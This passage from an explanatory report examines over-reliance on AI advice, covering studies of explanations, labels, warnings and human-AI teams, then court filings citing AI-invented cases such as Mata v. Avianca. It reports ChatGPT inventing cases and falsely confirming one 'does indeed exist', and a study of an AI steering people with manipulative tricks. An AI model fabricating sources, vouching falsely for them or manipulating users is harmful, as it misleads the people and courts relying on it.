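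This last possibility is the third mechanism, the effort of checking. A person who spends five minutes checking each answer will find an error about every 50 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time. If it is wrong 1% of the time, finding one takes more than eight hours. It is then tempting to skip the check, which may be reasonable if the errors are minor. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that similarly concludes that it can cost employers more to motivate people to oversee an AI properly as it becomes more reliable.

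Written reasons can make over-reliance worse if people read them instead of checking the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they decided whether to accept an AI system's changes to a hospital rota. When the changes came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the rota, which was what they needed to check, but they did not accept more of the advice. People can also skip easy checks, as lawyers do when they file citations they haven't looked up.

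### When reasons make checking easier

Whether an explanation helps probably also depends on how much effort it takes to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of an AI system that summarises a passage and explains its summary. Checking the explanation takes as much effort as reading the passage, so people tend to accept the summary without doing either.

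Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, in five experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a while, but if the AI also draws its route, anyone can see whether the line runs through a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. When the maze was easy, they made little difference, because people could solve it themselves.

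Formal proofs in Lean and the quotations in the story debates were extremely easy to check, because software did the checking. A rationale for calling a health proposal "not good enough" contains nothing that easy to check.

Simple explanations of a prediction may help too. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested them on software that predicts how a business process will turn out. Listing the facts that most influenced the prediction seemed to reduce agreement when the software was inaccurate, but had little effect when it was accurate. Ideally, explanations would reduce over-reliance in this way without increasing under-reliance, but the researchers say only that this style may do so.

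Another style of explanation described what would have changed the prediction. It improved people's performance, but they found it harder to understand and less satisfying than rule-based explanations. As in *Graphionale*, people did not necessarily prefer what helped them most.

Whether readers can check an explanation also depends on what they know. In an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, primary care doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions from pictures. Some received only an AI prediction, while others also received an explanation written by a language model (DHInsights, 2026). DHInsights reports that the explanations could do more harm than good in some situations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that lay people deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while the clinicians were more likely to catch its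 errors.

At MIT Solve, expertise gave no such protection. One likely reason is that an expert on start-ups can't check an explanation of a proposal's quality against a picture, as a doctor can with an explanation about a mole's border. If so, the doctors did better partly because of their training and partly because they had something to check.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to label text as AI-written. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly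 everyone believed them. A label also doesn't help readers find a false premise. There are still good reasons to require labels, such as honesty about who wrote a text.

Warnings do somewhat better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested them in conversations where an AI system used manipulative tricks to steer people towards a particular choice. Some participants received a warning before the conversation, and others received one when a trick appeared. Some people in each group also had to complete an extra step meant to make them think before continuing, which researchers call cognitive forcing.

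| Protection | Followed the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning beforehand | 60.0% |
| Warning beforehand, plus forced thinking | 59.3% |
| Warning during the conversation | 53.7% |
| Warning during the conversation, plus forced thinking | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning during the conversation produced a statistically significant drop. Forced thinking seemed to weaken the warning's effect, though that difference could be due to chance. No version made people better at flagging the manipulation. This is a bad sign, because the drop could then come from general suspicion, which would make people reject good recommendations too. We can't tell from these figures whether that happened, because they cover only recommendations that the AI was steering people towards.

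How much a warning harms results depends on the task. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) analyses teams that collect ideas from an AI assistant and keep only the best. Suppose a team has 10 ideas of its own and 10 equally good ones from the assistant, each with a random quality between 0 and 100. The best of the 20 averages about 95. If a warning leads the team to ignore half of the assistant's ideas, the best of the remaining 15 still averages about 94. The team loses little because it still has plenty of ideas to choose from. A doctor who ignores half of an AI system's correct diagnoses loses more, because the doctor has no surplus of good alternatives.

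People can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs like this, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations alone did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which makes it hard to persuade people to use them. Several of MIT Solve's screeners asked for the chance to form an opinion first, and Lane and colleagues note that reviewing each proposal could then take more time and effort.

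In MIT Solve's normal procedure, two people screen each proposal separately and meet only if they disagree. If both read the same AI rationale first, they are more likely to make the same mistake, and they won't meet to discuss it because they agree. Showing the rationale to only one of them would preserve an independent opinion without taking more staff time, though nobody seems to have tested this.

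Another remedy is to show reasons on both sides, as Yin and colleagues propose. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested this approach and found no significant improvement in decisions, partly because people made little use of the evidence. Two lists of reasons take longer to read than one, so people who already skipped the checks may skip the lists too. The human judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates on Covid-19 benefited from hearing both sides, but those debaters answered each other's points.

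An AI system can leave out its reasons and give only an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Ruth Cohen and colleagues compared four kinds of support in a study described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). People caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only the estimate. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026, they posted a revision with a more cautious title and reported that the differences between the kinds of support were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). The estimate may well help, but this study doesn't establish that, and the researchers conclude that no single kind of support works everywhere.

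Less specific advice can also lead to worse decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave doctors advice about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice was either a recommended treatment, a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Doctors who saw a recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw only what to avoid.

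Finally, an employer can pay people for correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones led people to seek and follow AI advice less, answer more accurately and say "I don't know" more often. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so ignoring it did no harm. With an AI that is usually right, the same incentive could also lead people to reject good advice.

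### People and AI together, or either alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with an AI system did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Companies and hospitals often assume that the combination will do better than either alone. The losses came in tasks where people made a decision, and results were better when they created something. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

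The last pattern makes sense because people who are better than the AI at a task can usually tell which of its suggestions to keep, while those who are worse will often overrule it when it is right, as did the user in the earlier example who scored 78 with help from a machine that scored 80 on its own. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate the models of 2026, which are better than most people at many more tasks, so the average may be a poor guide to today's systems. But the pattern suggests that human reviewers will find it harder to improve accuracy as the models get better.

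The sepsis study fits the pattern. If the doctors had always followed the recommended treatment, they would have made the best choice only 31.8% of the time. With that advice they made it 56.3% of the time, so they must have rejected much of the bad advice and still benefited somewhat from the AI. Doctors without AI did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other medical work shows more modest gains. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that staff who reviewed patients' records were more accurate with AI help but did not save a significant amount of time. This is consistent with staff still reading the records, since a large saving could mean that they had stopped.

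*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a model from MIT researchers that identifies when an AI assistant is likely to make a team more or less accurate, and how to intervene. A hospital could use these predictions to decide which cases a doctor should handle with AI advice and which without it.

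## Court filings and rulings that cite invented cases

Since 2023, lawyers and judges' staff have put cases and quotations invented by language models into court documents. This has happened even though lawyers who cite invented cases risk fines and suspension, and can check that a case exists by typing its citation into a free database. That is far easier than checking a diagnosis or a reason for rejecting a health proposal.

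### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. Schwartz's firm worked mainly in New York's state courts, and its research subscription gave little access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT instead, believing it was a kind of search engine.

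In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) quotes prompts that Schwartz gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy", where "tolled" means paused. ChatGPT agreed that it was, without citing any cases. Schwartz then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made some up. Castel quotes no prompt in which Schwartz asked whether the argument was right.

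Schwartz looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. It isn't clear whether the search took place before the first filing or only before a later one. The failed search was a sign that the case was fake, but Schwartz assumed it was unpublished or hard to access, and told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up." At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial legal databases. This answer was worthless as a check because ChatGPT had invented the case.

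A colleague, Peter LoDuca, had to sign the document because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for style, did not look up any of the cases, and declared under penalty of perjury that the contents were true. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case, he signed on the assumption that someone else had checked.

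Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The plaintiff's lawyers handed over excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The supposed *Varghese* opinion starts with a claim about the death of George Varghese, then switches to a claim by Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, but the case printed there is *J.D. v. Azar*.

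Castel jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake opinions. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them. The lawyers' own defence counsel accidentally listed three of the fake opinions as authorities in a brief, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

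### Why the number of detected cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for false material that a language model presents as fact.)

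Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 US entries in the October version of the list and found that 885 (59%) involved such people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. A separate British collection reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classed 64% of them as involving people or companies without lawyers, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

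A case gets onto Charlotin's list only if someone notices the false material and a court discusses it in a decision. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the court must also have found or implied that a party relied on the material, though the list includes some decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed. Charlotin must also learn of the decision, through referrals or targeted searches, which is easier in the United States because court records are more accessible there.

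The count can therefore move in the opposite direction from the error rate. Suppose people write 100,000 filings with AI in one year, and 2% of them cite an invented case. If courts mention a quarter of those 2,000 filings in their rulings, the list grows by 500. The next year, people write twice as many filings with AI, but the error rate falls to 1%, so there are again 2,000 bad filings. If courts are more alert and mention half of them, the list grows by 1,000, twice as much as the year before, even though the error rate has halved.

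For the same reason, the split between lawyers and other people doesn't show who is more careless. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group makes, and how often anyone checks them.

Charlotin's quarterly counts have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The total for 2026 so far is still 1,390, compared with 944 for all earlier years combined, and the most recent counts may rise as Charlotin learns of more decisions.

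*A Typology of Typos*, by Sobel, Liu and Park, examined citations in millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect of AI on the error rate. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced by Legal Theory Blog, roughly 6% of citations were defective throughout, including in the years before ChatGPT. A small effect could have gone undetected. If models had invented one citation in every thousand in 2025, the total would have risen only from 6% to 6.1%. The researchers also stress how hard it is to tell an AI invention from a human typing error on this scale.

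### The Ayinde judgment

In England, Frederick Ayinde challenged the London Borough of Haringey for not providing temporary housing while it reviewed a decision about his case. His lawyers' written grounds cited five cases that didn't exist. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* reports that the solicitors called these "minor citation errors". Mr Justice Ritchie couldn't establish whether AI had generated the fake cases, but he made the legal team pay costs and referred them to their regulators.

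The High Court then considered the case together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. In its June 2025 judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), the court pointed out a further error in the grounds. According to the grounds, the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, but under the Act a council "may" do so. Anyone could have found the error by reading the section in the government's database of legislation.

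Lawyers already had guidance on this risk. The solicitors' regulator had warned about invented material in November 2023, and the Bar Council had told barristers in January 2024 to verify whatever a language model produced. The barristers' regulator had also published a blog post about *Mata*. Solicitors are also answerable for work that others do on their behalf. But all of these safeguards relied on lawyers to do the checking, and nothing stopped an unchecked document from reaching the court.

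Sharp therefore addressed the people who run legal practices as well as individual lawyers. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures, and the court can be expected to ask in future cases whether they did. The judgment also says that a public reprimand will rarely be enough. A lawyer who deliberately puts false material before a court can go to prison. Years before ChatGPT, one barrister went to prison for 12 months after causing someone else to present a fake authority.

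More than a year later, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) traces the citation to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Rules about "using AI" may not help lawyers who think they are only using a search engine.

### Two withdrawn rulings

In July 2025, the US federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. Bloomberg Law (2025) reports that his order mentioned parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. A few weeks earlier, a decision by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a securities lawsuit had included made-up quotations from other cases. Both judges withdrew their rulings after people involved in the lawsuits pointed out the errors.

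Senator Charles Grassley asked the judges for an explanation. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Several people in his chambers normally review a draft, but this one went onto the public docket before they had done so. "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," Wingate wrote, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

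Judge Neals had a policy against such use of AI and a review before publication, but both safeguards failed. A law school intern broke the policy by using ChatGPT for research "without authorization, without disclosure", Neals wrote in a letter quoted by FedScoop. The review failed because someone released the draft too early, which Neals called "human error".

The judges' own accounts explain how the drafts got out, but not whether the normal review would have caught the mistakes. A reviewer who reads for style and reasoning, as LoDuca did, could approve an opinion full of invented quotations. Such errors are also more serious in a ruling than in a lawyer's brief, because a ruling has legal force as soon as the judge issues it, as Wingate's order did when it suspended a state law.

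### Three kinds of error

A case that doesn't exist is the easiest error to catch. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default free model. They classed a citation as invented if it led to no case or to one with a different name. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones.

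Even a low rate adds up over a whole brief. If each citation has a probability *p* of being invented, independently of the others, the chance of at least one invention among 20 citations is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

With *p* at 1.23%, this is about 22%, and at 6.57%, it is about 74%. Models in late 2026 may do better, especially if they look cases up in a legal database, but a lawyer can't safely check only a few of the citations.

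A real case that doesn't say what the filing claims is harder to catch than an invented one, because the case does appear in a database search and someone has to read the opinion to find the error. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised it with AI, and filed a correction the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

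Specialised legal software also makes mistakes. *Hallucination‐Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the company behind Westlaw. These tools search a legal database before answering, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That range includes false answers other than misdescribed cases, and the systems date from the GPT-4 era, so it is a poor estimate of how often current tools misdescribe a case. The results do show that a tool with access to real cases can still describe them inaccurately.

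The hardest error to catch is a weak argument built on accurate citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey. In those tests, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. No database, including Free Law Project's free case-law database, CourtListener, can flag a missing argument, so a lawyer who knows the client and the case has to look for it.

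Courts also have much less reason to step in when a lawyer argues badly. As Castel explains, the US rule on sanctions doesn't punish lawyers merely for being wrong about the law or for making an argument that is unlikely to succeed. Opponents usually complain about invented cases, but they will gladly accept an unnecessary concession. Charlotin's list is therefore a particularly poor guide to how often AI leads lawyers to argue badly.

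The list also cannot be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance for any of the three errors, because courts never see the false citations that lawyers catch and remove before filing.

### Promises and punishments

Some courts now make filers certify that they have checked their sources. A US state rule from 2026, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires them to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but decided against it. Lawyers who sign a federal filing already certify that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law, so another signature may add little, just as LoDuca's declaration under penalty of perjury didn't lead anyone to open the cases.

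Requiring people to attach the cases they cite might work better than requiring them to promise to read them. The news aggregator Particle News reports that Wingate now requires printed copies of every cited case with a final draft, as well as a second independent review. The copies have to come from a real legal database, because when the court in *Mata* asked for copies of the cited cases, the lawyers produced fake ones.

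Fines for lawyers are mostly small. Vaquill AI found dollar amounts in 158 US entries for cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The highest was $110,204.38, in an Oregon case where the court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the statements of law they supposedly supported was a cover-up. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest sooner.

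It is unclear whether punishment prevents new cases. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026, despite the publicity, but AI use also grew. Fear of sanctions, as well as better software, could explain the fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts. Bryan Garner, a columnist on legal writing, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check citations, and that law firms have little reason to publicise a change.

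Courts also disagree about whether to treat an error differently because AI made it. Sobel and colleagues think they shouldn't, since an AI invention and a human mistake can look the same on the page. This makes sense as a rule for punishment, because courts often don't know how the error arose. The list doesn't identify the AI tool in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. But knowing that a model wrote a brief is a good reason to check its other citations.

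Judges in England have had their own guidance on AI since December 2023. It warns that AI tools are a poor way to find new information "you cannot verify independently", though they may be useful for reminding judges of things they already know. This advice is sensible, but lawyers also had sensible guidance before *Ayinde*, and it did not prevent the citation of invented cases.

### Automatic citation checkers

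Software can do part of the checking. CourtListener's free lookup service compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. This catches most invented cases, but an obscure real case may also be missing from the collection.

Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on the harder errors. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added some false case summaries written by language models. The AI systems could search CourtListener and the web.

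| System | Errors it found | Share of its warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 17% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Errors are probably rarer in real briefs than in this test, so the share of false alarms would be higher there, and a busy lawyer might start to ignore its warnings. Claude Code's warnings were much more reliable, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

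GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed cases, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. The models also flagged some genuine citations as false when a CourtListener lookup couldn't find them. Of 132 such citations, Gemini flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

*Is this Citation on Point?* found a similar weakness in 14 models. When the researchers replaced the cited case with another one, the models detected the change 93% to 100% of the time. When the researchers changed only the cited page, so that it no longer supported the claim, the models detected the change 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions. The models tended to accept a page because it was about the right topic. Prompting them to check the cited page helped but also produced more false alarms.

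The checkers can still be useful for a second review. In Liu and colleagues' test, one found more than ten errors that human authors had made in the original briefs. But a clean report from such a system does not prove that the cited cases support the argument.

### People without lawyers

The best argument for AI drafting is that many people can't afford a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction may have a good defence but no idea how to write it down. A language model can turn the tenant's account into a readable document and suggest which laws apply. Charlotin's list can't show how often this goes well, because a court has no reason to mention the use of AI when a filing contains no errors.

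The tenant is also the person least able to check the result. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, and that people without lawyers often don't know that AI invents cases. Even Schwartz, with about 30 years in practice, turned to ChatGPT partly because his firm lacked full access to federal cases. In Canada, the free service CanLII covers judgments from every court and is largely complete for cases since 2001. One Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

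Filings that cite invented cases make work for other people. If a tenant without a lawyer cites six of them, the landlord has to pay a lawyer to look for them, or look for them alone if the landlord has no lawyer either. The judge's staff have to look as well. Courts have noticed that AI helps people write much longer documents, which adds to the work even when the citations are real.

Liu and colleagues worry that if courts only raise penalties, people without lawyers will give up on AI, while firms that can pay for databases will keep using it. They recommend better public access to case law, instructions for people who represent themselves, and automatic checking. For example, a court could run each citation through a lookup when a document arrives and send the filer a list of the cases it couldn't find. A person would have to review that list before the court punished anyone, because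 some of the unfound cases would be real.
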